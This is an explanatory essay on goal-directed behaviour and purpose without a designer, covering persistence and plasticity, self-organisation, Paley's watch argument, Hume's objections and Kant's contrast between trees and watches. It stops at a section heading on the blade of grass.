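# Goal-directed behaviour without a designer, and the analogy between organisms and machines

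## What a goal, a designer and self-organisation are

Teleology, from the Greek *telos*, "end", is the study of goals, functions and purposes. People explain many things teleologically: a knife is sharp in order to cut, a heart beats in order to move blood, a swallow flies south in order to reach warmth. The explanation of the knife is true because a cutler made it sharp so that it would cut. We can't point to such a maker for the heart or the swallow, and philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about what, if anything, makes teleological explanations of living things true.

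A watch and the bacterium *Escherichia coli* both seem to be for something, but only the watch has a known designer, meaning a mind that represents an end beforehand and arranges a system to serve it. The watch's gears, spring and hands all contribute to showing the time, and a watchmaker arranged them to do so. *E. coli* swims towards food. Quanta Magazine's *What Physical Life Force Turns Biology's Wheels* (2026) describes how the biophysicist Howard Berg built a microscope that moved its stage to keep one swimming cell in view, so that the record of the stage's movements traced the cell's path. The paths alternated between straight runs and tumbles, which left the cell facing a new way. Berg's theory was that the cell keeps running while the concentration of nutrients rises and tumbles when it drops. Runs towards food therefore last longer than runs away from it, and the cell drifts towards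 the food.

### Goal-directed behaviour

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that tends to reach or keep a particular outcome from varied starting points and despite disturbances. It combines persistence, the tendency to get back on course after a disturbance, with plasticity, the ability to reach the same end from different places or by different routes. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, illustrate both with a torpedo that homes in on the sound of a ship. A passing pod of whales may draw it off course, but it turns back towards the ship once the whales have gone, and it finds the ship whether the crew launches it from the south or the west. By contrast, a thrown ball deflected by a gust never returns to its old path, as McShea and Babcock (2024) point out in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*.

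Some writers distinguish between reaching a goal by different routes and reaching it from different starting points. *Mind Everywhere*, a paper on goals in biology, uses "diversity" to mean having several ways to reach one goal. For example, an animal can cool itself by sweating, panting, slowing its metabolism or sitting in the shade.

Lee and McShea also devised ways to measure persistence and plasticity. They measure persistence as how much more likely than chance a thing is to move towards the goal after a disturbance. Plasticity was harder to measure. In one or two dimensions, even something moving at random eventually reaches any given spot if no walls or repelling forces get in the way, so reaching the goal is not enough to show plasticity. They therefore measure how much longer the path becomes as the starting distance grows, compared with the path of something that heads straight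 for the goal. They tried both measures on *E. coli* climbing a chemical gradient and on a person following a heat gradient, and found that the two properties were partly independent. They conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and may be more than one thing. They set no score above which a system counts as having a goal.

A marble in a bowl is a problem for any definition of goal-directedness based on persistence and plasticity. It rolls to the bottom from every side and returns there after a push, yet few people would say it has a goal. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, who did much to establish these as the marks of goal-directedness, added a condition to exclude processes that follow from simple physical law. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, judges that no definition of this kind has both excluded the marble and handled the other hard cases, such as a salmon heading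 for a home stream that has dried up. Persistence and plasticity are therefore best used to identify candidates. Whether a candidate has a goal in some stronger sense needs a separate argument.

A function is what a part is for within a system, as a heart is for pumping blood. Okasha observes that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is, because antlers are a structure and not an activity. When an activity has both a goal and a function, the two may differ. Some freshwater plankton rise and sink over the course of a day. The philosopher Larry Wright, who made the example famous in 1973, held that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which experimenters can check with lamps. He thought its function was to keep their oxygen supply steady, while Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be escape from predators.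 On either view, the plankton respond to light but benefit from something else that varies with it.

Functions also differ from accidental benefits. Noses hold up spectacles, but that is not their function, and most theories of function try to respect this difference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026). Most also try to allow for malfunction, so that a heart that pumps badly still has the function of pumping. A thing can even have a function it never performs. Tugby's *Teleology* (2024) gives the example of a knife that is never used to cut anything.

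In the broad sense, behaviour can be goal-directed without anyone having the goal in mind. Researchers who study animal behaviour often use the term more narrowly, for behaviour that comes from a mental representation of the goal. Okasha describes one of their tests for this, from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. A rat learns to press a lever for a reward, and the experimenter then makes the reward unattractive to it. If the rat keeps pressing, Dickinson counts the pressing as habit rather than goal-directed behaviour. An insect that flies towards a light by instinct is goal-directed in the broad sense but not in the narrow one.

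Appearances are a poor guide to which sense applies. *Portia* spiders seem to survey the ground before making long detours to reach their prey, which they lose sight of on the way. This looks like planning, but experiments showed that the spider follows a rule of thumb, choosing its direction at each moment by the horizontal lines in its field of view. The broad sense is the useful one for comparing organisms with machines because it does not assume a mind in either.

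### Where a goal came from, and whose it is

Two questions about goal-directed systems are easily confused. The question of origin is how the system came to behave as it does. The question of ownership is whose goal the behaviour serves. If it serves the goal of a maker or user, the system has an extrinsic purpose, meaning one that somebody gives it. A system has an intrinsic purpose through its own organisation or activity, whatever anyone wants from it.

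Whether something was designed does not settle whether it has purposes of its own. A hiker who picks up a fallen branch and leans on it has a walking stick that nobody made, but its purpose is still the hiker's. So proof that nobody designed bacteria would not by itself show that bacteria have purposes of their own. Parents may have a daughter so that someone will take over the farm, but their plan does not make the farm her goal, and she may grow up wanting to be a dentist. Likewise, proof that engineers designed a machine would not by itself show that it has no purposes of its own.

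How the mechanism works from moment to moment is another separate question. One could explain every run and tumble of *E. coli* from its chemistry without explaining where bacteria came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar twentieth-century division between two kinds of explanation. Negative feedback, which uses the difference between a present state and a target state to reduce that difference, was meant to explain what goal-directed systems do, and natural selection was meant to explain why living things contain such systems.

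A system with an intrinsic purpose can still be guided by something outside it. A dung beetle uses the Milky Way to roll its ball in a straight line away from the dung pile, which lowers the risk that other beetles will steal the ball. McShea and Babcock use the beetle to argue that guidance often comes from a large structure surrounding the thing that moves. The trip still serves the beetle rather than the galaxy that guides it.

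The word "designer" covers three jobs: choosing the end, building the mechanism and using the product. Someone who whittles a spoon for her own soup does all three. On a ship, different people do them. Aristotle wrote in *Physics*, in the fourth century BC, that the helmsman knows what form a helm should have, while the maker knows what wood it needs and how to work it. He counted the user's art as a directing one too, because the user knows what the thing has to do.

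Whether a thermostat's builder also chooses its goal depends on the model. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, a paper on biological agency, notes that the set point, the target value that the device works to maintain, may be a number in a digital controller's program or a feature of an analogue controller's design. A factory that fixes the set point in the hardware both builds the mechanism and chooses the goal. If the thermostat has a dial, the householder chooses the goal and can change it daily. A dairy farmer uses the cow and influences what she is like by deciding which animals to breed, but he does not build her. An argument that a designer fills one of these roles does not establish that a designer fills the others.

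### Plato's craftsman and Aristotle's shipbuilder

The classic picture of purpose imposed from outside is in Plato's *Timaeus* (translated by R. G. Bury, 1929). A good maker finds the visible world in "discordant and disorderly motion" and brings it into order, following an eternal model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Timaeus* (2005), the model works more like a set of instructions than a building to copy, and the raw material of the world has no tendency of its own to develop towards a goal, so all the order has to come from the maker.

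He is limited, though, by the properties of his materials, which he cannot change. A massive covering would protect the brain best but would also dull sensation, so he has to compromise between the two. He also leaves lesser gods to make human bodies, so even in this story others build towards an end that one mind has set. Many Platonists, beginning with Plato's immediate successors, have read the story as a statement of principles that always hold, not as a report of an event. If it is read literally, living things are artefacts, and the good they tend towards lies outside them.

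Aristotle, Plato's pupil, kept the idea that nature has purposes but dropped the craftsman. He held that natural things have a source of movement and rest within themselves, whereas a bed has one only in so far as it happens to be made of wood. He borrowed an example from the sophist Antiphon, who said that if you planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, what came up would be wood and not a bed. The bed's form came from a carpenter and does not reproduce itself, but "man is born from man", as Aristotle puts it.

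In *Physics* II.8, Aristotle defends the claim that nature acts for ends. He considers the objection that rain falls because vapour cools, not in order to make the corn grow, and that teeth might likewise come up sharp in front and broad behind with no end in view. He answers that teeth come up this way always or nearly always, which coincidences do not, and that whatever is not coincidence must be for an end. He considers only these two options, but winter rain is also regular on his own account, and it is far from obvious that it falls for the sake of anything.

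Aristotle then considers the objection that purpose seems to need someone who deliberates, and nobody sees nature deliberating. He replies that art does not deliberate either, and that if the shipbuilder's art were in the wood, it would produce the same results by nature. Coope (2021), in *Aristotle on nature, deliberation, and purposiveness*, calls the remark about art puzzling, since some crafts plainly involve deliberation. It is less puzzling if Aristotle meant fully mastered skill. A practised writer spells "ship" purposefully without pondering how. On this reading, people deliberate when their skill is not enough, and the purpose lies in the orderly way each step leads to the result.

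Aristotle adds that the best illustration is a doctor who treats himself. The example is awkward because earlier in the same book he contrasts the self-treating doctor with nature. Such a man happens to be both doctor and patient, and his knowledge of medicine does not come from being a patient. An organism's source of growth is supposed to belong to it because of what it is. The image of the wood is better on that point, but Aristotle does not explain what could physically be in the wood that would do a shipbuilder's work.

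### Three senses of self-organisation

Modern attempts to explain goal-directed behaviour without a designer often appeal to self-organisation, the formation of order through interactions among a system's parts, without an outside plan. The definition fits pattern formation most directly. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019) applies the term to a system of many components when an observer sees a pattern in it that no central authority, inside or outside the system, has imposed. Its examples include flocks of birds, growing crystals and the stripes on animal coats. In a flock, each bird responds to its neighbours, and these responses together produce the flock's shape.

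Writers also use the word for self-regulation, in which a system holds some quantity steady, as a mammal does with its temperature. In its most demanding sense, the word means self-production, in which the parts of a system make, repair and replace one another and so keep it in existence. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* illustrates this by comparing an organism, which maintains itself and typically reproduces, with a soup of the same fats, proteins and nucleotides, which does neither. Immanuel Kant described something close to self-production in 1790 when he called organisms natural purposes, meaning natural things whose parts produce one another and exist for the sake of the whole.

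Pattern formation, self-regulation and self-production do not always occur together. A snowflake forms a pattern without regulating anything, while a thermostat regulates a room's temperature but does not help make its own components. An argument that starts from snowflakes and ends with organisms therefore probably uses "self-organisation" in more than one sense. Even within one sense, the label is less informative than it seems. In *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, Gershenson and Heylighen (2003) argue that an observer can see any dynamical system as self-organising by choosing a suitable description. They call self-organisation "a way of modelling systems, not a class of systems".

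### Five test cases

Any theory of purpose has to deal with things that combine these features in different ways, and five examples make a useful test. A mechanical watch has a maker who arranged its parts and a wearer who reads it. If it runs slow, it stays slow until somebody resets it. A household thermostat keeps a room near its set point. In older models, a strip of two metals bends as the temperature changes, which switches the heating on or off.

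A candle flame melts wax, the wick draws the wax up, and the burning vapour gives off the heat that melts more. Someone made the candle and lit it, but nobody shapes the flame, which recovers its form after a draught. The bacterium swimming towards food corrects its course by runs and tumbles, and it also builds and repairs its own cell. *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it does not take up, so what it steers by can differ from what it lives on, as may be true of the plankton.

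The last case is a trained neural network, a large set of simple calculating units joined by adjustable connections. A training procedure changes the strengths of these connections over many examples to improve a score called the training objective. People choose the score and write the procedure, but nobody writes out the resulting behaviour.

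## The argument that purposive order needs a designer

Defenders of the design argument start from purposive order, the fitting of parts to an end, and conclude that a mind arranged the parts. Most of them have wanted to prove that God exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Arguments for God's Existence* separates two steps, inferring a designer and then arguing that the designer is God. Only the first step bears on whether purposive behaviour always needs a mind behind it.

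### Three forms of the argument

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), gave a classic version of the argument from analogy to a character called Cleanthes, who compares the world to one great machine made of smaller machines. Applied to organisms, it runs:

1. Organisms resemble machines, because both have parts fitted to ends.
2. Machines have such parts because people designed them.
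3. Similar effects usually have similar causes.
4. So something like a human mind probably designed organisms.

This form of the argument depends above all on the resemblance in premise 1. Things can be alike without having similar origins. A dolphin and a submarine have similar shapes because both move through water, so we can't infer from their shapes whether both had makers. For the argument to work, the resemblance must be in features that depend on how a thing came about.

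An inference to the best explanation needs no comparison with machines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Design Arguments for the Existence of God* describes it as the typical pattern:

1. Organisms have parts fitted to ends.
2. A designer would explain this.
3. No other available hypothesis explains it as well.
4. So a designer probably made organisms.

Here the argument depends mainly on premise 3, which compares design with rival explanations. It may be reasonable to accept that premise in one century and not in the next, because someone has since thought of a better explanation. The best available explanation may also be poor, in which case it would be wiser to draw no conclusion.

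In *The Design Argument*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2018) reconstructs the argument in terms of likelihood. In statistics, the likelihood of a hypothesis is how probable our observations would be if the hypothesis were true. This is different from the probability that the hypothesis is true.

1. Organisms have parts fitted to ends.
2. This is more probable if a designer made them than if they arose by chance.
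3. An observation favours whichever of two hypotheses makes it more probable.
4. So the order in organisms favours a designer over chance.

The argument's conclusion is modest. *The design argument*, a teaching handout from the University of Notre Dame, illustrates the reasoning with coin flips. A fair coin has a probability of about 0.00097 of landing heads ten times in a row, while a coin weighted to land heads every time has a probability of 1. Ten heads therefore favour the weighted coin by about a thousand to one. The handout adds the proviso "all things being equal", which matters because if only one coin in a million is weighted this way, the odds after ten heads are still about a thousand to one that the coin is fair.

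The likelihood form depends on premise 2. To say how probable eyes are if there is a designer, we need some idea of what the designer wanted and was able to do. We have that for watches, because we know people want to tell the time. But a designer who cared only about rocks would be unlikely to make eyes. Sober has long raised this objection to arguments for a designer about whom we know nothing else.

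The likelihood form also compares only the hypotheses included in it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of finding eyes is 0.1 if there is a designer and 0.000001 if matter came together by chance. If the two hypotheses were equally probable beforehand, a designer is now 99.999% probable. Now suppose there is a third hypothesis, a gradual process without a mind, which gives eyes a probability of 0.2, and that all three start out equally probable. The new probability of each is its likelihood divided by the sum of all three likelihoods, so the probability of a designer is now only about 33%.

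| Hypothesis | Likelihood | Result with two hypotheses | Result with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | 0.1 | 99.999% | 33.3% |
| Chance | 0.000001 | 0.001% | 0.0003% |
| Gradual process | 0.2 | not considered | 66.7% |

The eyes still favour a designer over chance by 100,000 to 1, but that no longer makes a designer probable. The result also depends on how plausible the gradual process was to begin with. If it starts with a probability of only 1%, and the other two hypotheses share the rest equally, the designer ends up at about 96%. The dispute over organisms is therefore mostly about the third row, the gradual process. As Sober notes, creationists who argue from the complex adaptations of organisms contend that evolution by natural selection cannot be the right explanation.

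### Paley's watch

The English clergyman William Paley, in *Natural Theology* (1802), imagines crossing a heath and finding first a stone and then a watch. For all he knows, the stone has always been there. He can't say the same of the watch once he has looked inside. A coiled spring turns a drum, a chain transmits the motion, and toothed wheels regulate it so that a pointer turns at a steady pace. The wheels are brass, which does not rust, and the cover is glass, so that one can see the hour without opening the case. If the parts were shaped or arranged differently, the watch would not run, or would not tell the time. Paley concludes that somebody must have understood its construction and designed it for its use.

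He then argues that this conclusion would be no weaker if the finder had never seen anyone make a watch, or if the watch ran badly or contained parts whose use he couldn't discover. The finder also wouldn't be satisfied to hear that the metal had to take some form or other, or that a "principle of order" in things had arranged it. Paley says he has no idea what such a principle could be, apart from a watchmaker's intelligence.

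The argument rests on the general claim that "there cannot be design without a designer." If "design" means an arrangement that somebody intended, the claim is true by definition, but we still have to show that somebody intended the arrangement of an eye. If "design" means only that the parts fit together and do something useful, an eye plainly has it, but we need evidence that such an arrangement requires a designer.

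### The watch that makes watches

In his second chapter, Paley supposes that the watch also makes another watch like itself as it runs, using a mould, or lathes and files, built into the works. He argues that this strengthens the case for a watchmaker, even though the watch on the heath may now have come from an earlier watch. He reasons that the power to make watches is a further contrivance, more impressive than all the rest, so the finder should admire the maker's skill even more.

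To show that the earlier watch does not replace the maker, Paley distinguishes between producing a thing and being the author of its arrangement. A stream may be said to grind corn, but it only drives a mill that somebody had already arranged. According to Paley, the first watch contributes no more than this to the second. Whoever put the lathes and files into the first watch is the maker of both, and made the second with a different set of tools.

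Tracing the watches further back does not help either. Each one shows as much contrivance as the next, so a thousand ancestors bring the finder no closer to an explanation than one did. Even an infinite series would not help. Paley compares it to a hanging chain, which gets no closer to supporting itself as more links are added.

The fourth chapter of *Natural Theology* applies this reasoning to living things. A hen knows nothing of the inside of her egg and can't change one feather of the chick. Human parents have no more knowledge or control. A father causes his child only as a gardener causes a tulip, and nobody thinks the gardener designed the flower.

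This is partly right, because copying a mechanism does not explain it. If every watch in the line had an identical mechanism, that mechanism would be as puzzling in the first watch as in the last.

It is much less clear that the discovery strengthens the case for a designer. The finder has more order to explain, so it is even less probable that the watch came together by chance in one go. But he can also now consider that the watch might come from a line whose members were not all alike. An ordinary watch has no ancestors, so he had only a maker and chance to choose between. In the worked example, the discovery adds a third row to the table as well as lowering the already tiny figure for chance, but Paley counts only the lower figure.

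Paley states the condition under which a long ancestry would help explain the watch. "If the difficulty were diminished the further we went back", he writes, going back indefinitely might exhaust it. He denies that it diminishes, but his example assumes this answer, because each watch produces another like itself. If the copies instead varied a little, and those that worked better left more copies, the early watches could have been much simpler than the late ones. Charles Darwin later developed this possibility for organisms.

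Simpler ancestors are not enough to explain the watch without a designer. Each improvement needs its own explanation, or one could make the design argument again at every step. The first ancestor must also be able to copy itself, and if copying takes a full set of lathes and files, it is almost as hard to explain as the latest watch. Chemistry and the theory of self-reproducing automata can address how simple a self-copying thing can be, but Paley could not settle this by inspecting a finished watch.

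The mill stream is a poor comparison for a different reason, which is that it would flow in the same way without the mill, and changing it would not produce a different mill. The parent watch, by contrast, contains the moulds for the next one, so a change in a mould would change the offspring. The parent therefore explains why its offspring has this arrangement rather than another, though not why there are such arrangements at all. Kant had already pointed out that a tree can produce others of its kind and a watch cannot. Paley sets the parent aside because it does not understand what it makes, but in doing so he assumes what he has to prove, that order can come only from something that understands it.

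### Hume's objections and the replies to them

Hume had made that last point in the *Dialogues*, twenty-three years before Paley's book appeared. The sceptic Philo first suggests that the world looks more like an animal or a plant than a watch, because matter circulates through it and it continually repairs its own waste. If like effects have like causes, as Cleanthes holds, then the world probably came from something like birth or growth. Philo suggests that a comet might be the seed of a new world. He does not believe this, but he wants to show that Cleanthes's rule supports generation at least as well as design. He adds that we often see minds arise from generation but never the reverse.

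The third speaker, the orthodox Demea, replies that if the world could sow the seeds of other worlds, that power would be one more argument for design. Paley would later give the same reply about the watch. Philo answers that a tree passes on its order to the next tree without knowing anything about it, and that insisting this order ultimately comes from design is "begging the question". Cleanthes has no ready answer, though he remains sure that common sense is against Philo.

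Earlier in the *Dialogues*, however, Cleanthes describes a case that supports Paley. He imagines that books breed like plants, so that a copy of the *Iliad* grows from a parent copy, and says that nobody who read it could doubt that the first *Iliad* came from a mind. He is probably right, so reproduction does not always remove the need for an author. But a book carries meaning in a language, and we know what languages are for because we use them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most critics of the argument observe that the order we find in nature is unlike an engraved sentence.

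Philo complains more generally that the analogy between the world and a machine is weak. We are certain that a house had a builder because we have seen builders produce houses, but the evidence gets weaker as a new case becomes less like those we have seen. People who inferred from the circulation of blood in animals that sap circulates in plants were wrong, and a plant resembles an animal far more than the universe resembles a house. Cleanthes replies that stairs are plainly made for legs to climb and that legs are plainly made for climbing, though he admits that the second inference is less certain.

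Paley has a better reply because he starts from organs instead of the whole universe, and an eye is much more like a telescope than the universe is like a house. The eye and the telescope both bend light to form an image. A fish's lens is rounder than a land animal's, as the laws of optics require for light that arrives through water.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a further defence, that Paley's argument is not an analogy. On this reading, because people already accept that watches have makers, he uses the watch to work out how we recognise design, and then applies the same test to the eye. Hume's complaint about distant resemblances would then not apply. But the argument would need a stronger premise, that no unguided process can produce this kind of order. One could support it by citing the many cases in which a mind did produce such order, but that brings back Hume's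 questions about evidence. One could instead hold that we simply see the connection with mind, as we do when we read a text, but this will not persuade anyone who does not see it.

Philo also objects that the sample is unrepresentative. Human thought is one cause among many, at work on one small planet for a short time, and he sees no reason to make "this little agitation of the brain" the model for everything. Nobody has watched worlds form, and we have only one universe to study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Newton also generalised from a few local observations to all the matter in the universe, and nobody thinks he was wrong to try. That is a fair answer if the complaint is only that the sample is small. But astronomers could test Newton's law on comets and planets he had not used to find it, and it is hard to name a similar test for a designer whose aims are unknown.

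The main problem with applying the argument to organisms is how we select the sample. Almost all the things we know the origin of, and whose parts are fitted to ends, are human artefacts. We have to leave organisms out because their origin is in question. Everything in a sample of artefacts will have come from a mind, whether or not organisms needed one.

Philo's rival account of order revives an idea from the ancient philosopher Epicurus. He reasons that a finite number of particles, moving for ever, must eventually fall into every possible arrangement. Most arrangements break up at once, but any that can maintain themselves will last, and these will look designed. Philo argues that we should not be surprised that an animal's parts fit together, because an animal whose parts did not fit would die. This reasoning has a gap, because endless motion could repeat a limited cycle of arrangements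 and never reach the rest. Cleanthes objects that survival explains only what survival requires, and that people could have survived with one eye and one ear, and without camels or magnets. Philo concedes that his hypothesis is incomplete.

In the fifth chapter of *Natural Theology*, Paley attacks a similar idea, that every possible form once arose and living things are the ones that remain. He argues that we would then find many more of the forms that could survive, such as whole nations of people without fingernails, and that plants and animals would not fall into regular groups of similar species. He also points out that we never see forms being produced this way now. These are good objections to a process in which each form arises separately out of chaos, but they are weaker against one in which new forms descend from old ones, because common descent would produce groups of similar species.

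The regress objection is that a designer's mind, which contains an orderly set of ideas, also needs explaining. Philo argues that if order in matter needs a cause, so does order in ideas. If ideas can fall into order by themselves, perhaps matter can too, and we might as well stop at the material world. Cleanthes replies that we can know a thing's cause without knowing the cause of that cause, and says, "I have found a Deity; and here I stop my inquiry." Ordinary reasoning supports him, since an archaeologist who digs up a pot infers a potter without first explaining where potters come from. Philo answers that scientists trace particular effects to more general causes, whereas Cleanthes has explained one orderly thing by another that needs explaining just as much.

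This objection weakens some forms of the argument more than others. Paley holds that there can never be "order without choice". If so, an orderly mind needs an earlier mind to have chosen its order, and Paley's point about the hanging chain applies to a series of minds as well as to a series of watches. He can end the series only by accepting one case of order that nobody chose, which would make his rule false. The likelihood form avoids this problem because it contains no such rule. The puzzle about the designer's mind affects that form only to the extent that it makes a designer less plausible before we look at any organisms.

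### The maker's purpose and the animal's

If a mind did arrange the first organisms, that would settle where purposive order came from, but not whether the purposes of living things belong only to their maker.

Paley's own examples leave room for doubt about his comparison of organisms to watches. A watch tells the time for its owner and gains nothing by doing so. In *Natural Theology*, however, Paley writes that an animal's organisation leads it to habits "beneficial and salutary to itself". The woodpecker's bill and tongue lead it to search decaying trees for insects, which it eats. Paley takes the match between the bird and its food as further evidence of a designer, but it is also a way in which the bird differs from the watch. The example does not prove that woodpeckers have intrinsic purposes, because an animal can benefit from an organ without having a purpose of its own.

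Paley also asks why God would make anything as roundabout as an eye when he could have willed animals to see without one. He suggests that only visible contrivance could reveal God's wisdom to rational creatures. On this account, God made the hawk's eye partly so that people would infer a maker, a purpose separate from the hawk's own use of it to find mice.

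## Kant on why an organism is not like a watch

Twelve years before Paley's book, the German philosopher Immanuel Kant asked what would make a natural thing a purpose in its own right, rather than just useful to something else. He answered this in the second half of his *Critique of Judgement* (1790, translated by J. H. Bernard, 1914), where he contrasts a tree with a watch. His conclusion is more guarded than a defence of purpose without a designer, although the contrast can read like one.

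### Sand, pine trees and a hexagon

Kant calls the usefulness of one thing to another "relative purposiveness". For example, pines grow well in sandy soil, and the sea left wide tracts of sand in northern regions when it withdrew. Kant asks whether nature laid down the sand for the sake of the pines. If so, the sand was an end too, and the sea withdrew as a means to it. But we can explain the sand by the movements of the sea, without any purpose. Relative purposiveness points to a purpose of nature only if the thing that benefits is itself a purpose of nature, and we can't discover that by observing what benefits from what.

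Kant's other example is the far north, where snow lets sledges run, reindeer dig moss out from under the snow, and the sea carries driftwood to people who need fuel. All this suits the inhabitants, but Kant sees no reason why anyone has to live there. The usefulness of camels to people, which Hume's Cleanthes had mentioned, is also of this kind.

Kant therefore turns from a thing's usefulness to its form. He imagines a traveller who finds a regular hexagon drawn in the sand of a seemingly uninhabited country. The traveller doesn't attribute it to the wind, the sea or passing animals, because it seems infinitely unlikely that they would produce a figure that fits a concept so exactly. He concludes that somebody who had the concept drew it.

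The hexagon is a purpose in Kant's special sense, a thing that exists because of a concept of it. Teufel, in *Kant and Teleology*, stresses that this definition refers to the concept that caused the thing, not to what the thing is for. A purpose in this sense is by definition the work of something that has concepts.

A regular shape does not by itself show that someone drew it. Snowflakes have six sides, and nobody draws them. Kant says later in the book that we must always treat regular bodies as mechanically possible. The traveller's inference is good because he knows roughly what wind and waves do to sand.

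Organisms seem to call for the same inference. Gambarotto and Nahas (2022), in *Teleology and the Organism*, begin with Kant's example of a bird. Kant's point is that nature working blindly could have taken a thousand other forms without producing the way a bird's parts fit together. But the traveller infers an artist, whereas birds come from eggs and trees from seeds by regular natural processes. A natural purpose therefore has to be a product of nature as well as a purpose.

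### How a tree produces itself

Kant's provisional definition is that a thing is a natural purpose if it is "both cause and effect of itself". This sounds impossible, since a cause can't depend on its own effect in order to exist. He explains it by describing three ways in which a tree produces itself:

- **As a species.** A tree produces another tree of the same kind. No single tree makes itself, but the species does, because each generation is the effect of the last and the cause of the next.
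- **As an individual.** A tree grows, which differs from the way a sand dune gets bigger when the wind adds more sand. The tree takes in raw material and turns it into its own kind of substance before building with it, so what it grows from is partly its own product.
- **Part by part.** The tree produces its leaves, but the leaves also support the tree, and stripping them repeatedly will kill it. A bud grafted onto another tree still grows into a plant of its own kind. Kant suggests that we could even think of every twig as a separate tree living on its neighbour like a parasite.

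Kant adds in passing that when an injured plant loses a part that neighbouring parts need, the remaining parts may supply what is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* treats the mutual upkeep of the parts as the most important of the three.

Each step in these cases is an ordinary cause with a later effect, so nothing has to exist before itself. This year's leaves, for example, feed the growth of wood that will bear next year's leaves. The process is unusual because its steps keep leading back to the same kinds of part, and because the tree lasts only as long as this continues.

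### Two conditions, and a watch that meets one of them

Kant thinks the phrase "cause and effect of itself" is too loose, so he looks for an exact version. Ordinary causation runs in one direction, from cause to effect, but causation that involves purposes can seem to run both ways. For example, a house brings in rent, and the prospect of rent was the reason for building it. Teufel calls this pattern a "teleological loop". The loop poses no problem here because the rent and the thought of the rent are different things, and only the thought existed before the house was built.

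A natural purpose has to meet two conditions:

1. Its parts, in both their existence and their form, are possible only through their relation to the whole.
2. Its parts combine into a whole by being "reciprocally cause and effect of each other's form".

A watch meets the condition about the whole. A wheel has its particular size and number of teeth because of the watch it belongs to, and the watchmaker had the whole watch in mind when deciding which parts to make. The watch fails the condition about mutual production. One wheel moves the next and is there for the sake of the others, but the others did not make it. Kant lists what a watch can't do as a result:

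- One wheel does not produce another.
- One watch does not produce other watches by organising material from outside.
- A watch does not replace parts it has lost.
- Its other parts do not make up for one that was missing from the start.
- It does not repair itself when it goes wrong.

Paley's imaginary watch that makes watches would have the second of these abilities, but its wheels would not make or maintain one another. Kant does not list self-regulation, so by his test a thermostat is no closer than a watch to being an organism.

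Kant says that a machine has only the power to move, while an organism also has "formative power", which it uses to organise unorganised materials and which it passes on to them. He thinks that comparing this power to art says too little, because an artist stands outside the work. A comparison with life comes closer, but it leads to difficulties of its own.

In *Kant on Vital Forces and The Analogy with Life*, Nunez explains why Kant has difficulty attributing an organism's organisation to either living matter or a soul. For Kant, a living thing acts from an inner principle such as desire, while matter is inert and moves only when something outside moves it, so living matter would be a contradiction. The alternative is to add a soul to the body. If the soul uses the body as a pilot uses a ship, the organised body already exists and still needs explaining. Nunez compares this to explaining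 how a horse maintains itself by pointing to its rider. If the soul instead builds the body, as a shipbuilder builds a ship, the body is no longer a product of nature.

Kant cannot explain this formative power, just as Aristotle could not explain how the shipbuilder's art could be in the wood. Strictly speaking, Kant writes, the organisation of nature has "nothing analogous to any causality we know". He therefore uses the term "formative power" only to name what needs explaining.

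### A purpose that nobody had in mind

The two conditions seem to conflict because a natural purpose apparently needs a prior idea of the whole but can't have one. If the parts of a tree are possible only through the whole, something about the whole has to settle what the parts will be. But the whole tree doesn't exist until its parts do. A watchmaker has an idea of the whole watch before making it, and that idea settles what the parts will be. If an idea in somebody's mind had produced the tree in the same way, the tree would be a work of art and not a natural product.

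Kant sees the danger, and adds "if this is not a contradiction" when he introduces the term. He does not think that bringing in God would remove the danger. People appeal to a divine maker because they believe nature could not produce organisms by its own laws, so they can hardly still count organisms as products of nature.

Kant's solution is to treat the idea of the whole as the "ground of cognition" for the person judging the tree, rather than as the tree's cause. The idea is how that person understands why the parts belong together. A botanist who knows what a whole oak is like can see why it has deep roots and broad leaves, but her idea did nothing to produce the oak. In Kant's terms, the concept of a natural purpose is only regulative, meaning that we use it to direct our inquiries. We would use a constitutive concept to state what an object is.

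Kant treats the conflict between mechanism and purpose in the same way. "All material things are possible by mechanical laws alone" and "Some material things are not" can't both be true, and he thinks reason can prove neither. But he holds that we can adopt both as rules for judging things. We should look for mechanical causes everywhere, as far as we can, and also think of organisms in terms of purposes. A physiologist who asks what a valve in a vein is for, and then works out how the flow of blood shuts it, follows both rules.

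The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this does not fully reconcile them, because we still need to know how to seek a mechanical explanation of something while believing that we can't understand it without purposes. Kant answers that we should treat mechanical processes as means within a purposive whole. He even tentatively allowed that higher species might have developed from lower ones by natural processes, and he thought that an embryo forms new structure rather than being a miniature adult that merely grows. But he insisted that both processes had to begin with matter that was already organised.

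Kant scholars disagree about what it means to regard a tree "as if" it were designed when we don't believe it is an artefact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several of their answers. Hannah Ginsborg thinks we hold organisms to standards, so that we can say a heart ought to pump without supposing that anyone intended it to. Kreines agrees that the idea of a purpose includes a standard, but denies that, for Kant, organisms are in fact purposes. Beisbart thinks standards are unnecessary, because we already think of a natural thing as like an artefact when we think of its parts as produced by one another and by the whole.

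Breitenbach argues in *Biological Purposiveness and Analogical Reflection* that the right model for an organism is our own reason rather than an artefact. On her reading of Kant, reason sets itself ends and organises its own capacities to reach them. Her reading fits the text, since Kant rejects any exact analogy with human art and then speaks of "a distant analogy with our own causality according to purposes". It also explains how the comparison can cover self-organisation, which a watch lacks. But the comparison then depends even more heavily on minds, since reason is now the only clear example of a thing with purposes.

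### The blade of grass

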